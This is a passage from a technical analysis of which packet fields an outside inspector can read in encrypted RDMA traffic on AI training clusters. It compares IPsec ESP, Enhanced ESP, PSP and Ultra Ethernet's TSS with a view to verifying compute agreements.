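If the cluster also uses VXLAN, the readable addresses depend on both the IPsec mode and whether packets are encrypted before or after the VXLAN headers are added. One configuration in NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload* wraps a tenant's packets in VXLAN and then applies ESP in transport mode. This leaves the addresses of the two VXLAN endpoints readable but encrypts the tenant's number, the inner MAC addresses and the inner IP addresses, so it hides as much as tunnel mode. In Juniper's cluster, the switches add the VXLAN headers,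 so packets that the cards had encrypted in transport mode would be wrapped after encryption. An inspector between two switches could then read the outer addresses, the tenant's number and the GPUs' own addresses.

### Traffic class and congestion bits

Transport mode leaves the 6-bit DSCP field and the 2-bit ECN field in the original IP header, where the inspector can read them as on an unencrypted network. ESP does not authenticate the IP header in front of it, so a congested switch can still set the ECN bits, and the receiving card can still respond to them.

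In tunnel mode, IPsec's architecture standard has the sender copy the DSCP and ECN fields from the original header to the new outer header by default, although an operator can substitute other DSCP values. Switches then mark congestion in the outer header. When the far end of the tunnel decrypts the packet, it transfers the mark to the inner header. Otherwise, RoCEv2 senders would get no signal to slow down. An operator who wants congestion control to work through the tunnel therefore has to leave the congestion marks readable.

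The congestion notification that a receiver sends back is itself a RoCEv2 packet, so ESP encrypts its operation code along with the rest of the BTH. If the operator has given these notifications their own traffic class, the DSCP field still identifies them.

### The SPI and the sequence number

IPsec organizes its keys in security associations. Each covers one direction between two endpoints, with one key and one counter. The receiver uses the SPI, an arbitrary 32-bit number, to find the right association for an incoming packet. An inspector can use the destination address and SPI to group packets that belong to the same association, but cannot tell from the SPI which program, job or queue pair sent them.

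The two directions of a conversation have separate SPIs, which need not be related. The inspector can pair them by their addresses if only one pair of associations exists between those addresses. When the two ends replace a key, they create a new association with a new SPI. The inspector then sees packets with the old SPI stop as packets with the new one, whose sequence numbers start from 1, appear between the same addresses, and can usually join the two into one stream.

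The ESP sequence number goes up by one for each packet in the association. Our 1 MiB write raises it by 256 in one direction, and the acknowledgements raise the counter of the reverse association. MACsec's counter covers only the packets on a single cable, whereas ESP's sequence number stays with the packet from one endpoint to the other. Two taps on different cables can therefore recognize the same packet by its SPI and sequence number, and measure its delay or detect that it was lost between them. A tap on one of several paths can also estimate the association's traffic on all of them. If the packets spread evenly over eight paths, the tap sees roughly every eighth number, and the missing numbers show how many packets took other paths.

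At 400 Gb/s, a single association with full-size packets would use up a 32-bit counter in about six minutes, as on a MACsec link. ESP has optional extended sequence numbers, which work like MACsec's XPN. NVIDIA's VXLAN example enables them, but the RoCE example doesn't. An operator who copied the RoCE example onto a busy 400 Gb/s link would need a new association every few minutes, and the inspector would see a new SPI each time.

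### How many connections share an SPI

The number of streams an inspector can separate depends on how finely the operator divides traffic into associations. Each association protects the packets that match its selectors. The standard selectors are IP addresses, the protocol number and port numbers.

| One association per direction for each | Traffic that shares an SPI | Finest division an inspector can see |
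|---|---|---|
| Pair of gateways | Everything between the servers behind them | The two groups of servers |
| Pair of IP addresses | All queue pairs between two cards | Pairs of cards |
| 5-tuple | Queue pairs with the same UDP source port | Groups of queue pairs |
| Queue pair | One RDMA connection | Single connections |

NVIDIA's example for RoCE sets up one security association in each direction between a pair of IP addresses, with SPIs 1000 and 1001. Its selectors don't specify ports, so if two cards had a hundred queue pairs between them, an inspector would see only two SPIs. The inspector could see the total volume of traffic but couldn't tell whether it belonged to one connection or a hundred.

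Adding the ports would not always give each queue pair its own SPI, because queue pairs often share a source port. In the forum thread *Where's the procedure of packing network protocol header in RoCE v2?*, a user found that six queue pairs, numbered 275 to 280, all used source port 49152. One association per 5-tuple would have given all six the same SPI.

Standard selectors can't single out an individual queue pair, because its number is in the BTH, which IPsec treats as payload. Taranov's *sRDMA* presents a different design, an extension of InfiniBand in which the application installs keys for each connection. The card processes the security header after the BTH, so the BTH has to be readable when the packet arrives. This design would let an inspector read the destination queue pair, which is far more useful than an arbitrary label.

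Operators also have a practical reason to use fewer, broader associations, because a card has to store the key and counter of each one in its own limited memory. *EESP Stateless Encryption* (Xia, 2026) lists AI networks among the environments where this storage can become the bottleneck even though the hardware encrypts fast enough. A card that exchanges data with 1,000 others needs 2,000 associations if it has one per address pair and direction. If it had 100 queue pairs to each peer and separate associations for each, it would need 200,000. I therefore expect RDMA networks to usually assign associations by address pair, which would leave little of the connection structure visible.

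### Path hashing and ESP inside UDP

ESP also encrypts the UDP source port, the entropy field that switches use to spread RoCEv2 traffic over the fabric. The 5-tuple values a switch can still hash are then the same for every packet between two cards, so all their traffic takes one path, however many queue pairs it comes from.

A switch could hash the SPI instead, which always comes directly after the IP header. Antony and Klassert report in *Multiple UDP Source Ports for ESP in UDP Encapsulation* that few current network devices can use the SPI to sort traffic, while nearly all can use UDP ports. With IPv6, the sender can also vary the flow label.

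Another option is to put a new, unencrypted UDP header in front of ESP. Engineers invented this format to get IPsec through devices that translate addresses, and cloud networks use it widely. It adds 8 bytes, which would bring the example frame to 4,202 bytes in transport mode. By default it doesn't help with path hashing, because both ports are 4500 in every packet.

Antony and Klassert's draft proposes varying the source port. The two ends first set up an ordinary association on port 4500, which they keep as a fallback. The initiator then opens a new source port between 49152 and 65535, requests another association from it, and uses that port for the new association's packets. It repeats this for each processor core or receive queue. Every association has its own key, SPI and counter, and switches can send each association's packets along a different path.

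An inspector learns little from the readable port itself, since it identifies the same association as the SPI, but benefits from having more associations to tell apart. Antony and Klassert acknowledge that devices on the path would see more separate flows and could analyze traffic by port. The number of flows would reflect how many cores or queues the machines have, so an inspector could not treat it as the number of RDMA connections.

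### What the key exchange reveals

The two ends usually agree on keys through the Internet Key Exchange protocol (IKEv2), which uses UDP ports 500 and 4500. They send the first two messages unencrypted because they don't yet share a key. These messages contain public keys, random values and the algorithms on offer for the exchange itself. They encrypt the contents of all later messages, including their identities and the selectors and SPIs of the associations they create.

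The header of each IKEv2 message stays readable, including two 8-byte session identifiers, a message number and the exchange type. An inspector can log which addresses set up keys with each other and when they ask for further associations. A request for an additional association has the same exchange type as a request to replace an old one, so to tell them apart the inspector has to wait and see whether traffic on an existing SPI stops.

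Some operators may not use IKEv2 on the fabric. Nir describes data centers in which a central controller configures IPsec on the hosts, with IKEv2 as an option. In NVIDIA's examples, an administrator types the keys into each machine. Without IKEv2, an inspector on the accelerator network would see new SPIs appear with no exchange before them.

### IPsec on RDMA network cards

Because RDMA bypasses the kernel, the network card has to do all the IPsec processing. In this setup, which NVIDIA calls full offload, the card adds the ESP header, numbers the packets and encrypts them. In its documentation, NVIDIA lists support on encryption-enabled BlueField-2 DPUs and on ConnectX-6 Dx, ConnectX-6 Lx and ConnectX-7 cards, and expects newer generations to support it too. Plain ConnectX-6 cards can't do it. Full offload needs Linux kernel 6.6 or later.

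NVIDIA warns that bandwidth may be limited on BlueField-2 and ConnectX-6 Dx when an application uses 100 Gb/s or more and much of that is IPsec traffic. It also rates tunnel mode as alpha-level when a virtual machine controls the encryption. The RoCE example uses transport mode, which looks like the easier choice for an operator on these cards but leaves the servers' addresses readable.

In the same example, a virtual machine encrypts its RoCE traffic and the host then adds two VLAN tags, numbered 10 and 5, before the frame leaves. Both tags are readable on the cable. If an operator uses such tags to keep tenants apart, an inspector can sort the encrypted traffic by tenant without a key. The documentation shows that the hardware can encrypt RoCE this way, but not how many AI clusters do so.

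### Enhanced ESP

A proposed successor to ESP would let operators choose how much of the inner headers to leave readable. Klassert, Antony and Hopps (2026) describe it in the IETF draft *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, last updated in August 2026. EESP would exist alongside ESP. It has no assigned protocol number yet, and the only implementation the draft lists is alpha-level code for Linux.

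EESP was designed partly because devices in the middle of the network can't tell what an ESP packet contains or which options the two ends have agreed on. An EESP packet starts with an 8-byte base header that routers and firewalls may read. This header includes a version number, a 16-bit Session ID and the SPI. Optional fields follow, then a full 64-bit sequence number and the IV.

The Session ID can divide one association into as many as 65,536 smaller ones, each with its own key and counter. The sender may assign them by processor core, network path, traffic class or a combination of these. The card computes each key from a single root key and the Session ID, and can do so afresh for every packet, so it doesn't have to store them all. This removes much of the memory overhead that favors coarse associations. If operators used Session IDs this way, an inspector would see finer streams than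 under ESP, but the streams would still be unlabeled.

EESP also has a crypt offset setting, modeled on PSP's. The sender authenticates the first part of the protected data but leaves it unencrypted. Klassert and colleagues say this is meant to expose information about the inner flow to "middleboxes", which are devices such as routers and firewalls along the path. They expect it to be used mainly inside data centers.

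The offset counts in units of 4 bytes and starts at a 4-byte header that gives the type of the inner protocol. Since all the headers of a RoCEv2 packet are multiples of 4 bytes long, the operator can stop exactly at the end of any of them:

| Last readable header | Transport mode | Tunnel mode, inner IPv4 | Tunnel mode, inner IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner IP header | Does not apply | 6 | 11 |
| UDP header | 3 | 8 | 13 |
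| BTH | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| RETH, if present | 10 | 15 | 20 |

In transport mode, an offset of 6 would make the UDP source port, queue pair, operation code and packet sequence number readable again while keeping the payload encrypted. MACsec's fixed offset of 50 exposes these fields too, but also a few bytes of payload. EESP senders can also choose a different offset for each packet. For the 1 MiB write, a card could use 10 for the first packet, which has a RETH, and 6 for the other 255. Using 10 throughout would reveal 16 bytes of data, or eight 16-bit numbers, in each of those 255 packets.

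The field allows offsets up to 63 units, or 252 bytes, but the receiver sets the real limit. *IKEv2 negotiation for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, 2026) has each end announce the largest offset it accepts. If one end announces no limit, the other must not use the option. A receiver has to drop any packet that exceeds its limit and should then delete the association. The announcement travels in the encrypted part of the key exchange, so an inspector can't read the limit, but it can read the offset in every packet that has one. It can also read where the protected data begins, which a tap needs to separate headers from payload.

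The draft lets the two ends omit the sequence number in data centers where a higher protocol already rejects repeated packets, so an inspector might not see it. The two ends must then send the IV explicitly. If the sender generates IVs by counting, as is common with AES-GCM, the inspector can use them to count packets instead.

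## What does PSP leave readable, and who decides?

Enhanced ESP takes its crypt offset from PSP. Like IPsec's transport mode, PSP normally leaves the original IP header readable, so an inspector can see which two servers are communicating. The new UDP header and 16-byte PSP header that follow are also readable. The sender decides how much of the original packet to leave unencrypted. With RoCEv2, the sender could encrypt everything from the UDP ports onwards, leave the queue pair readable, or leave the memory address and transfer length readable as well.

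### A key for every connection

Many tenants share Google's servers, and Google wanted every connection to have its own key. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) reports that software encryption was using about 0.7% of Google's processing power, so the company wanted to move the work to network cards. The cards had to support millions of TCP connections at once and up to 100,000 new ones per second.

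TLS can't protect UDP traffic, and it ties the card's state closely to the kernel's. IPsec works with any transport protocol, but the cards store the state of each security association in a table. At 256 bytes per entry and one entry per direction, 10 million connections need:

256 bytes × 2 × 10,000,000 ≈ 5 GB

Ordinary network cards had far less memory than that. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh also give IPsec's lack of per-connection keys as a reason. This overstates the standard's limits, since IPsec's selectors can include port numbers, but it fairly describes the hardware they looked at, which manufacturers had designed for a small number of tunnels between sites.

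A PSP receiver doesn't need the table. Its card holds two secret 256-bit device keys and computes each connection's key from the SPI in the incoming packet. Li (2024), in *Implementation and Performance Evaluation of PSP Protocol*, gives the calculation, which amounts to:

session key = CMAC_D(counter ‖ version label ‖ SPI ‖ key length)

CMAC is a function that uses AES and a key, here the device key D, to turn an input into 16 bytes that nobody can predict without the key. The sign ‖ means the card joins the four inputs end to end. The card runs CMAC once with the counter at 1 to get a 128-bit session key. For a 256-bit key, the card runs CMAC again with the counter at 2 and joins the two results. An inspector can read or look up all four inputs, but can't compute the session key without D.

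The sender never gets the device key. The receiver's card produces an SPI and its session key, and software on the receiving machine passes both to the sender over a secure channel. The sender's software can then give its own card the session key with each packet.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, it must be impossible to read the device key out of the card, and operators usually replace it daily. The card keeps the old key for existing connections until the next replacement. So even a cooperative operator couldn't give an inspector one device key that opens all of a card's traffic. But the session keys pass through the operator's software. To decrypt recorded packets for an inspector weeks later, the operator has to save those keys when the connections start, because the card can't recompute them once the device key has been replaced twice.

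PSP doesn't prescribe how the two machines exchange keys, so what an inspector sees of the exchange depends on the operator's software. netdevconf's *PSP security protocol intro for netdev developers* (2024), the slides of a talk by a Google engineer, describes two models. In one, the machines exchange keys over a separate connection. In the other, they start an ordinary TCP connection and upgrade it to PSP, so the inspector can read that connection's ports before the encryption begins. The separate connection looks like the better fit for RDMA, where programs already exchange queue-pair numbers and memory keys over TCP before they start. The programs could add the SPI and session key to that exchange, but they would have to encrypt it, or anyone on the cable could read the key. *Using the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2) for PSP* (Smyslov, 2026) proposes a third model, which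 supplies PSP keys through IPsec's key exchange. An inspector would then see the IKEv2 messages and could read their headers.

### The PSP packet

For one of the middle packets of the 1 MiB write, in transport mode over IPv4, the frame looks like this:

| Part of the frame | Bytes | To an inspector without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | Readable, no protection |
| IP header with the servers' addresses | 20 | Readable, no protection |
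| Outer UDP header | 8 | Readable, ordinary checksum only |
| PSP: next header | 1 | Readable, authenticated |
| PSP: header extension length | 1 | Readable, authenticated |
| PSP: crypt offset (6 bits) | 1 | Readable, authenticated |
| PSP: version (4 bits) and flags | 1 | Readable, authenticated |
| PSP: SPI | 4 | Readable, authenticated |
| PSP: initialization vector | 8 | Readable, authenticated |
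| PSP: virtualization cookie (optional) | 0 or 8 | Depends on the crypt offset |
| Inner UDP header, BTH, payload, ICRC | 4,120 | Depends on the crypt offset |
| ICV | 16 | Random-looking |
| Ethernet frame check sequence | 4 | Readable, no protection |
| Whole frame | 4,198 or 4,206 | |

A tap can recognize PSP by the destination port in the outer UDP header, which is 1000 by default. The source port is an entropy field, so switches can spread flows over several paths using the UDP ports they already hash. Google listed this spreading as a design goal. To do the same with ESP, a network needs either switches that can hash the SPI or the extra UDP header described in the last section.

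PSP's next-header field gives the type of the protected packet: 6 for TCP, 17 for UDP, and 4 or 41 for a complete IPv4 or IPv6 packet in tunnel mode. PSP leaves this field readable, while ESP puts the same information in its encrypted trailer. An inspector can therefore separate PSP-protected TCP traffic, which in an AI cluster is mostly management and some storage, from UDP traffic, but can't tell from this field alone whether the UDP traffic is RoCEv2.

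The header extension length counts 8-byte units after the first eight bytes, so it is normally 1, or 2 if the packet has a cookie. The version is 0 for AES-GCM with a 128-bit key and 1 for a 256-bit key. The remaining bits include one that shows whether a cookie is present and two named "sample" and "drop". *psp_security*, a Rust implementation, abbreviates these two to S and D in its header diagram. The cookie is meant for virtualized networks and can carry data about a tenant's network.

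PSP adds no padding, so an inspector can find the size of the unencrypted RoCEv2 frame by subtracting 40 bytes from the length of the PSP frame, or 48 if the extension length is 2.

Tunnel mode brings the example frame to 4,218 bytes. When it runs between individual network cards, it hides as little as IPsec's tunnel mode does. Google's test programs support tunnel mode, but the Linux drivers presented at netdevconf in 2024 supported only transport mode.

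### The crypt offset on RoCEv2

As in EESP, the crypt offset counts units of 4 bytes. In PSP, the count starts directly after the initialization vector. An example in the documentation for Scapy, a Python tool for building and inspecting packets, confirms this by encrypting a small tunnel-mode packet with an offset of 5. The 20 bytes after the initialization vector, the inner IP header, stay unchanged, and the UDP header after them becomes random-looking bytes.

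If the packet has a cookie, it comes directly after the initialization vector and so uses up the first two units. With an offset of 0, the cookie is encrypted, as the test cases in Google's *psp-open-source project* confirm. To expose the same RoCEv2 header in a packet with a cookie, the sender has to set the offset two higher:

| Last readable field | Transport mode | Transport mode with cookie | Tunnel mode, inner IPv4 | Tunnel mode, inner IPv6 |
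|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDP ports | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| UDP header | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| BTH | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| RETH, if present | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |

Google's examples use offsets of 1, 6 and 11, which leave the packet readable only through the ports. A network operator can learn a lot about TCP traffic from the ports but very little about RoCEv2, where the destination port is always 4791 and the source port is only an entropy value.

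An offset of 5 reveals much more. It exposes the 8-byte inner UDP header and the 12-byte BTH in all 256 packets of the write, while the whole payload stays encrypted. With a 128-bit key and no cookie, each packet's PSP header starts with the bytes 11-01-05-01, which indicate a UDP packet inside, a header without extensions, an offset of 5, and version 0.

An offset of 9 leaves the RETH readable too. As with EESP, a sender that wants to reveal the RETH but no data has to use 9 for the first packet only and 5 for the rest. The PSP header allows a different offset in every packet, although a given card may not support this.

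Acknowledgements also limit which offset an operator can choose. Their UDP header, BTH, acknowledgement header and ICRC add up to 28 bytes, or 7 four-byte units. An offset of 5 leaves the message counter encrypted, 6 reveals it, and 7 reveals everything. An offset of 9 would point past the end of the protected data and make the packet invalid, so an operator can't set 9 for all RoCEv2 traffic.

The sender decides how much to leave readable, which in practice means the software the operator runs on the sending machine. The receiver reads the offset from the packet to find where to start decrypting, so the two ends don't have to agree on it beforehand. An inspector can read it too, so it doesn't have to guess where the encryption starts, as it does with MACsec. An agreement could therefore specify a value, such as 5 for RoCEv2 data packets, and a tap could flag every packet with a different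 one, but the inspector can't make a sender use that value. The sender can expose at most 252 bytes, as in EESP.

Not all engineers who build the hardware assume the offset is a good idea. In the second half of the netdevconf slides, Singhai Jain, Acharya and Burra list "Crypto offset, good/bad?" among the points to consider for encryption in network cards.

All of these values follow from the packet format and describe what an operator could do with RoCEv2. Linux can't yet set this up because it supports PSP only for TCP connections, according to the kernel documentation. Google's RDMA transport, Falcon, runs over PSP.

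### Reasons to leave transport headers readable

Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh explain that the offset lets Google sample and inspect packets inside its network and work out which application sent them. They call it "a critical visibility feature" that IPsec couldn't offer. Google has all the keys, but its switches don't. Giving every switch or monitoring device the keys to millions of connections would be far riskier than leaving a few header bytes unencrypted.

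*Considerations around Transport Header Confidentiality* (Fairhurst and Perkins, 2021), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how network operators use readable transport headers. Most of these uses also apply to RoCEv2 with an offset of 5. Gaps in the sequence numbers reveal lost packets, and a number that arrives late reveals reordering. The delay between a data packet and its acknowledgement gives the round-trip time, and operators can use a tap in the middle of the path to find which side of it the delay comes from. They can do all of this at a point they choose, without adding test traffic.

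The difference between throughput and "goodput" matters most to an inspector. Throughput is all the data a connection sends in a given time, while goodput excludes data the sender had to resend. Fairhurst and Perkins note that measuring throughput requires only a way to recognize the packets of one flow, whereas measuring goodput requires something like a sequence number. If the network loses packet 5,100 of the 1 MiB write and the card resends it, an inspector who can read the BTH sees the same sequence number twice. With an offset of 0, the second copy has a new initialization vector and different ciphertext, so it looks like new data. Standard RoCEv2 cards often respond to a loss by resending everything from the missing packet onwards, so on a congested fabric an inspector who can't read the BTH could noticeably overestimate how much data the accelerators exchanged.

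The IETF has also given a lot of weight to the case against readable headers on the public internet. Networks have used them to block or slow down particular companies' traffic. Combined with other data, headers can reveal users' habits and locations. Readable headers also lead to "ossification", in which firewalls and other devices come to depend on a protocol's exact layout, so nobody can change it without breaking them. The IETF regards mass surveillance as an attack that its protocols should resist, but it has also stated that they shouldn't do so by making networks unmanageable. Fairhurst and Perkins leave it to each protocol's designers to balance these concerns.

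Inside an AI cluster, the privacy argument is weaker because one company usually runs the servers, the switches and the monitoring. It is stronger if the operator rents servers to tenants, who may not want the operator to see how their jobs communicate. An outside inspector raises a related concern, because queue pairs and transfer sizes can reveal how a company divides a model among its accelerators, which many companies would treat as a trade secret.

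Ossification would be a problem for inspections. A tap that looks for the BTH 12 bytes before the payload would misread traffic once the operator switched to a protocol with a different header. Operators are changing protocols, as MRC and MetaRoCE show. An agreement that fixed an offset of 5 would therefore need a procedure for updating it. Without one, operators would have a reason to keep an old protocol, or an excuse for unreadable traffic under a new one.

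Fairhurst and Perkins point out that when the headers are hidden, observers fall back on less reliable heuristics, such as the size and regularity of packets.

### One SPI per connection

An inspector can learn more from PSP's SPI than from IPsec's if the operator gives each connection its own key, as Google intended. In NVIDIA's IPsec example, two cards have one association in each direction, however many queue pairs they use. With a separate PSP key for each queue pair, 100 queue pairs would appear as 200 SPIs. The SPIs wouldn't reveal the queue pair numbers, but even with an offset of 0, the inspector could use them to count the connections, see when each one starts and stops, and measure how much data it carries.

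The format doesn't require this. PSP allows a key per connection, and in Linux the receiver assigns each key to a single TCP socket. For RoCEv2, an operator might treat all queue pairs with the same UDP ports as one connection, or use one key for all traffic between two cards. PSP removes the memory shortage that favors broad associations in IPsec, since the receiving card stores nothing per connection.

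As with IPsec, an inspector needs both the SPI and the destination address to identify a connection. The top bit of the SPI shows which of the receiver's two device keys is in use. If that bit changes in all new connections to a card, the operator has replaced the card's device key. Existing connections can keep their SPI through one replacement but must get a new one before the second. If the operator replaced keys daily during a training run that lasted weeks, every connection would change its SPI at least every two days. To follow a connection, an inspector would have to match the old SPI with the new one by address and timing.

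The other 31 bits allow about 2.1 billion SPIs per device key. At Google's peak rate of 100,000 new connections per second, a card would run out of SPIs after six hours and have to replace the device key early. RDMA connections in a training cluster last much longer, so the daily key replacement would normally happen before the SPIs ran out.

### Timestamps in the initialization vector

PSP has no sequence number and relies on the protocol inside to reject repeated packets. PSP cards take the initialization vector from a clock to keep it unique. According to Li, it is a 64-bit timestamp that increases in picoseconds, and the card combines it with the SPI to form the 12-byte nonce.

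An inspector can use the timestamp to see when the sending card processed the packet. Google's slides from netdevconf list round-trip estimates as one use for it, and an observer can measure delays in a similar way. If a tap subtracts the packet's timestamp from its own clock, the result includes an unknown constant, because the two clocks may not agree. But if the result rises by five microseconds from one packet to the next, the second packet probably waited that much longer in a switch between the card and the tap. The inspector can therefore measure congestion without reading ECN bits.

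A single clock on the card also puts all of its connections on a common timeline, so the inspector can sort packets into the order the card sent them, even if they took different paths through the fabric. The SPI and timestamp together are unique at a given receiver, so the inspector can also recognize the same packet at two taps, as with ESP's sequence number.

Timestamps are worse than sequence numbers for counting packets. At 400 Gb/s, the 4,198-byte frames of the 1 MiB write leave the card about 84 nanoseconds apart, so the timestamps in neighboring packets differ by about 84,000. Suppose a sampling tap catches two packets from the same card with timestamps that differ by 8.4 million. The card can't have sent more than about 100 full-size frames in that time, but it might have sent none. With ESP, the gap in sequence numbers would give the exact packet count for that association.

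Software without a clock this precise can use a 64-bit counter instead, which lets the inspector count packets but not see their timing. The two are easy to tell apart because a counter goes up by one per packet and a clock by tens of thousands or more.

### Standardization and the 2026 proposals

For several years, PSP's only specification was the one Google released with its code. In June 2026, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, released version 1 of its own PSP specification. Linux has supported PSP since version 6.18, but only with network cards that can do the encryption, because the kernel has no software implementation.

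At the Netdev conference in July 2026, a panel on PSP discussed several further changes, and each would affect what an inspector can read.

The first is a cluster mode with a group key, in which many machines share one key instead of using one per connection. If the SPI identifies the group, all members' packets may carry the same SPI, and an inspector could then no longer use it to separate connections. The IP addresses, the outer source port and anything that the crypt offset exposes would remain readable. With a shared key, timestamps alone also no longer guarantee unique nonces. If two cards with synchronized clocks both send full-size packets at 400 Gb/s, they will by chance use the same picosecond about 140 times a second, reusing a nonce each time. A group mode therefore needs something unique to each sender, either in the nonce or in the calculation of the key. If the packet carried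 a sender number, the inspector could read it and identify the sending card, even in tunnel mode. A group key would also simplify disclosure, because an operator could let an inspector decrypt the whole group's traffic by sharing one key.

A RoCEv2 packet inside PSP currently has two UDP headers, and the inner one adds almost nothing. Native encapsulation of RoCE could remove it by placing the BTH directly after the PSP header. The example frame would then shrink by 8 bytes, and the offset that exposes the BTH would drop from 5 to 3, and the one for the RETH from 9 to 7. RoCE would also need a new value in the next-header field, which would let an inspector tell RDMA from all other traffic with an offset of 0. Neither ESP nor today's PSP allows this.

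Randomizing the initialization vectors would remove the timestamps, so an inspector could no longer read the card's clock, sort packets by it or measure queueing with it. The inspector could still use the vectors to recognize the same packet at two taps. Drawing 64 random bits for each packet would be a poor method on a fast link, because after 2³² packets, or about six minutes at 400 Gb/s, the chance that two packets under the same key have the same value is roughly 40%. A card could instead encrypt a counter or a timestamp with a separate key, which produces random-looking values that never repeat.

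The panel also discussed optional protection for IP addresses. Switches need the addresses in the front IP header to deliver the packet, so in transport mode the protection can only be authentication. The inspector could still read both addresses, and the receiver would notice if someone changed them in transit.

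## What do Ultra Ethernet, Falcon and InfiniBand leave readable?

Ultra Ethernet, a newer transport for AI clusters, already uses the kind of group key that the PSP panel discussed. Its encryption layer, the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS), puts a readable group number in every packet. If the operator creates one group per job, an inspector without the keys can tell which packets belong to the same job. MACsec, IPsec and PSP have no field meant for this. Falcon, Google's transport, runs inside PSP, so the PSP settings determine what an inspector can read. Native InfiniBand has neither Ethernet nor IP headers, so none of these schemes can encrypt it directly.

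### Ultra Ethernet without encryption

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, released its first specification in June 2025. According to its version list, the current version is 1.0.3, from July 2026. Like RoCEv2, Ultra Ethernet Transport (UET) writes into remote memory and normally runs over UDP and IP, but it has no queue pairs. *Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that a separate receive queue for every peer takes too much memory in very large systems. A UET sender instead addresses a queue by job number, process number and resource index. The two network cards track lost packets in a temporary "packet delivery context", which they set up with the first data packet.

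Two transport headers come after UDP. The delivery header, usually 12 bytes, contains the packet sequence number and the numbers that identify the delivery context. The semantic header is 44 bytes in its standard form and contains the job number, the memory key, the buffer offset and the length of the whole request. It also contains a 32-bit initiator number, where a communication library would normally put the sender's rank (its position within the job).

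UET repeats the full destination address in every packet because packets may arrive in any order. An inspector who samples one unencrypted packet in a hundred would therefore see the job, the sender's rank and the size of almost every large transfer. With plain RoCEv2, the same sampling would usually miss the one packet that contains the transfer's size.

### The TSS header

Encryption is optional in all of UET's profiles, as the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) states. When an operator turns it on, the sender inserts the TSS header between the UDP header and the delivery header. For one of the packets of the 1 MiB write, over IPv4 and with the standard semantic header, the frame looks like this:

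| Part of the frame | Bytes | To an inspector without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | Readable, no protection |
| IP header | 20 | Readable, addresses authenticated |
| UDP header with the entropy field | 8 | Readable |
| TSS: association number, flag and type bits | 1 | Readable, authenticated |
| TSS: secure domain identifier | 3 | Readable, authenticated |
| TSS: secure source identifier (optional) | 0 or 4 | Readable, authenticated |
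| TSS: epoch | 2 | Readable, authenticated |
| TSS: packet counter | 6 | Readable, authenticated |
| Delivery header | 12 | Depends on the offset |
| Semantic header | 44 | Depends on the offset |
| Payload | 4,096 | Encrypted |
| ICV | 16 | Random-looking |
| Ethernet frame check sequence | 4 | Readable, no protection |
| Whole frame | 4,226 or 4,230 | |

The field widths come from the security chapter of the Ultra Ethernet specification, version 1.0.1 (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025). The software chapter gives the domain identifier 31 bits instead of 24, but that would leave no room in a 12-byte header for the flag that indicates a source identifier. Later release notes list no change to the header's layout.

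TSS authenticates the IP addresses, which neither ESP nor PSP does in transport mode. Like them, it leaves the DSCP and ECN fields unauthenticated.

### Where encryption starts

As with PSP, an offset sets how many bytes of the transport headers stay readable. If the operator leaves 12 bytes readable after the TSS header, an inspector can read the delivery header and follow individual contexts by their sequence numbers. With 56 bytes, the inspector can also read the semantic header, including the job number, the sender's rank and the transfer length.

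The semantic header also has shorter forms of 32 and 20 bytes. If a card left 56 bytes readable in a packet with the shortest form, the last 24 would be payload. The specification requires encryption of all payload, so the operator would have to choose a smaller offset or vary it by packet, which the specification allows. The same requirement means TSS has no equivalent of the authentication-only modes in MACsec and ESP.

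PSP writes its offset into every packet, but TSS stores it in each card's table of security settings and has no header field for it. An inspector would have to get the offset from the operator or search for the point where the bytes start to look random.

The specification lets operators choose how much secrecy to give up for visibility. Rambus, which sells TSS designs to chip makers, says readable transport headers help with inspection and debugging. But the threat model advises leaving as little unencrypted as possible. It also treats side-channel attacks on the readable headers as out of scope, so TSS is not designed to stop an observer from drawing conclusions from them.

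### Entropy and traffic classes

The UDP source port, which serves as the entropy field, stays readable, so switches can choose paths without supporting TSS. When UET runs directly over IP, a 4-byte entropy header replaces the UDP header.

In UET's default delivery mode, the sender may change the entropy value with every packet, so an inspector can't use it to count connections. Ordered delivery keeps a context's packets on the same path, so a port that stays constant through a long transfer suggests that mode. Each acknowledgement carries the entropy value of the packet it acknowledges, which can help an inspector match the two directions of traffic, although other packets may have the same value.

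With UET, the DSCP field reveals more than with RoCEv2 if the operator follows the specification's recommendations. UET puts bulk data and control traffic such as acknowledgements into different traffic classes. Operators can also give retransmitted packets their own DSCP value, so that switches are less likely to discard them again. An inspector could then subtract repeated data from the total even when both transport headers are encrypted. With PSP at an offset of 0, an inspector couldn't do this unless the operator marked retransmissions similarly.

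### Which packets belong to one job

A secure domain is a group of network cards that share a key, and its identifier must be unique within the reachable network. The specification describes several ways to assign domains:

| Operator's choice | What the domain identifier shows |
|---|---|
| One domain per job | Which packets and cards belong to the job |
| Several jobs in one domain | Only that the cards share a domain |
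| One server with many clients | Which packets belong to that service |

If each job has its own domain, an inspector can collect the source addresses that appear with each domain identifier. If 4,096 cards send packets labeled with domain 17, that job uses at least 4,096 cards. This count would be one of the most useful numbers on the network for an agreement that limits the size of training runs, and the inspector could get it by sampling packets in the middle of the fabric.

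However, the number of domains is not a reliable count of jobs. Administrators may keep a domain and reuse it for the next job to save setup time. The specification also suggests the client-server arrangement for inference clusters that serve different models to different tenants. Those tenants could share one identifier, so the inspector would have to separate them by source address or source identifier.

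Operators don't have to use TSS with UET. Broadcom (2026) lists MACsec, PSP and TSS group keys as security options for AI networks. If an operator ran UET inside PSP with an offset of 0, the inspector would see an SPI but no domain identifier.

### Group keys and sender keys

In direct mode, the simplest, all cards in a domain encrypt with the same key. Each card has its own packet counter, so two cards will often reach the same count. To keep the nonces different, the sender combines the 64 bits of epoch and counter with an identifier for the card. AES-GCM's usual 96-bit nonce has 32 bits left for this, enough for an IPv4 address but not an IPv6 address. The specification therefore requires direct mode over IPv6 to include the 32-bit source identifier, which gives the inspector a second label for the sending card.

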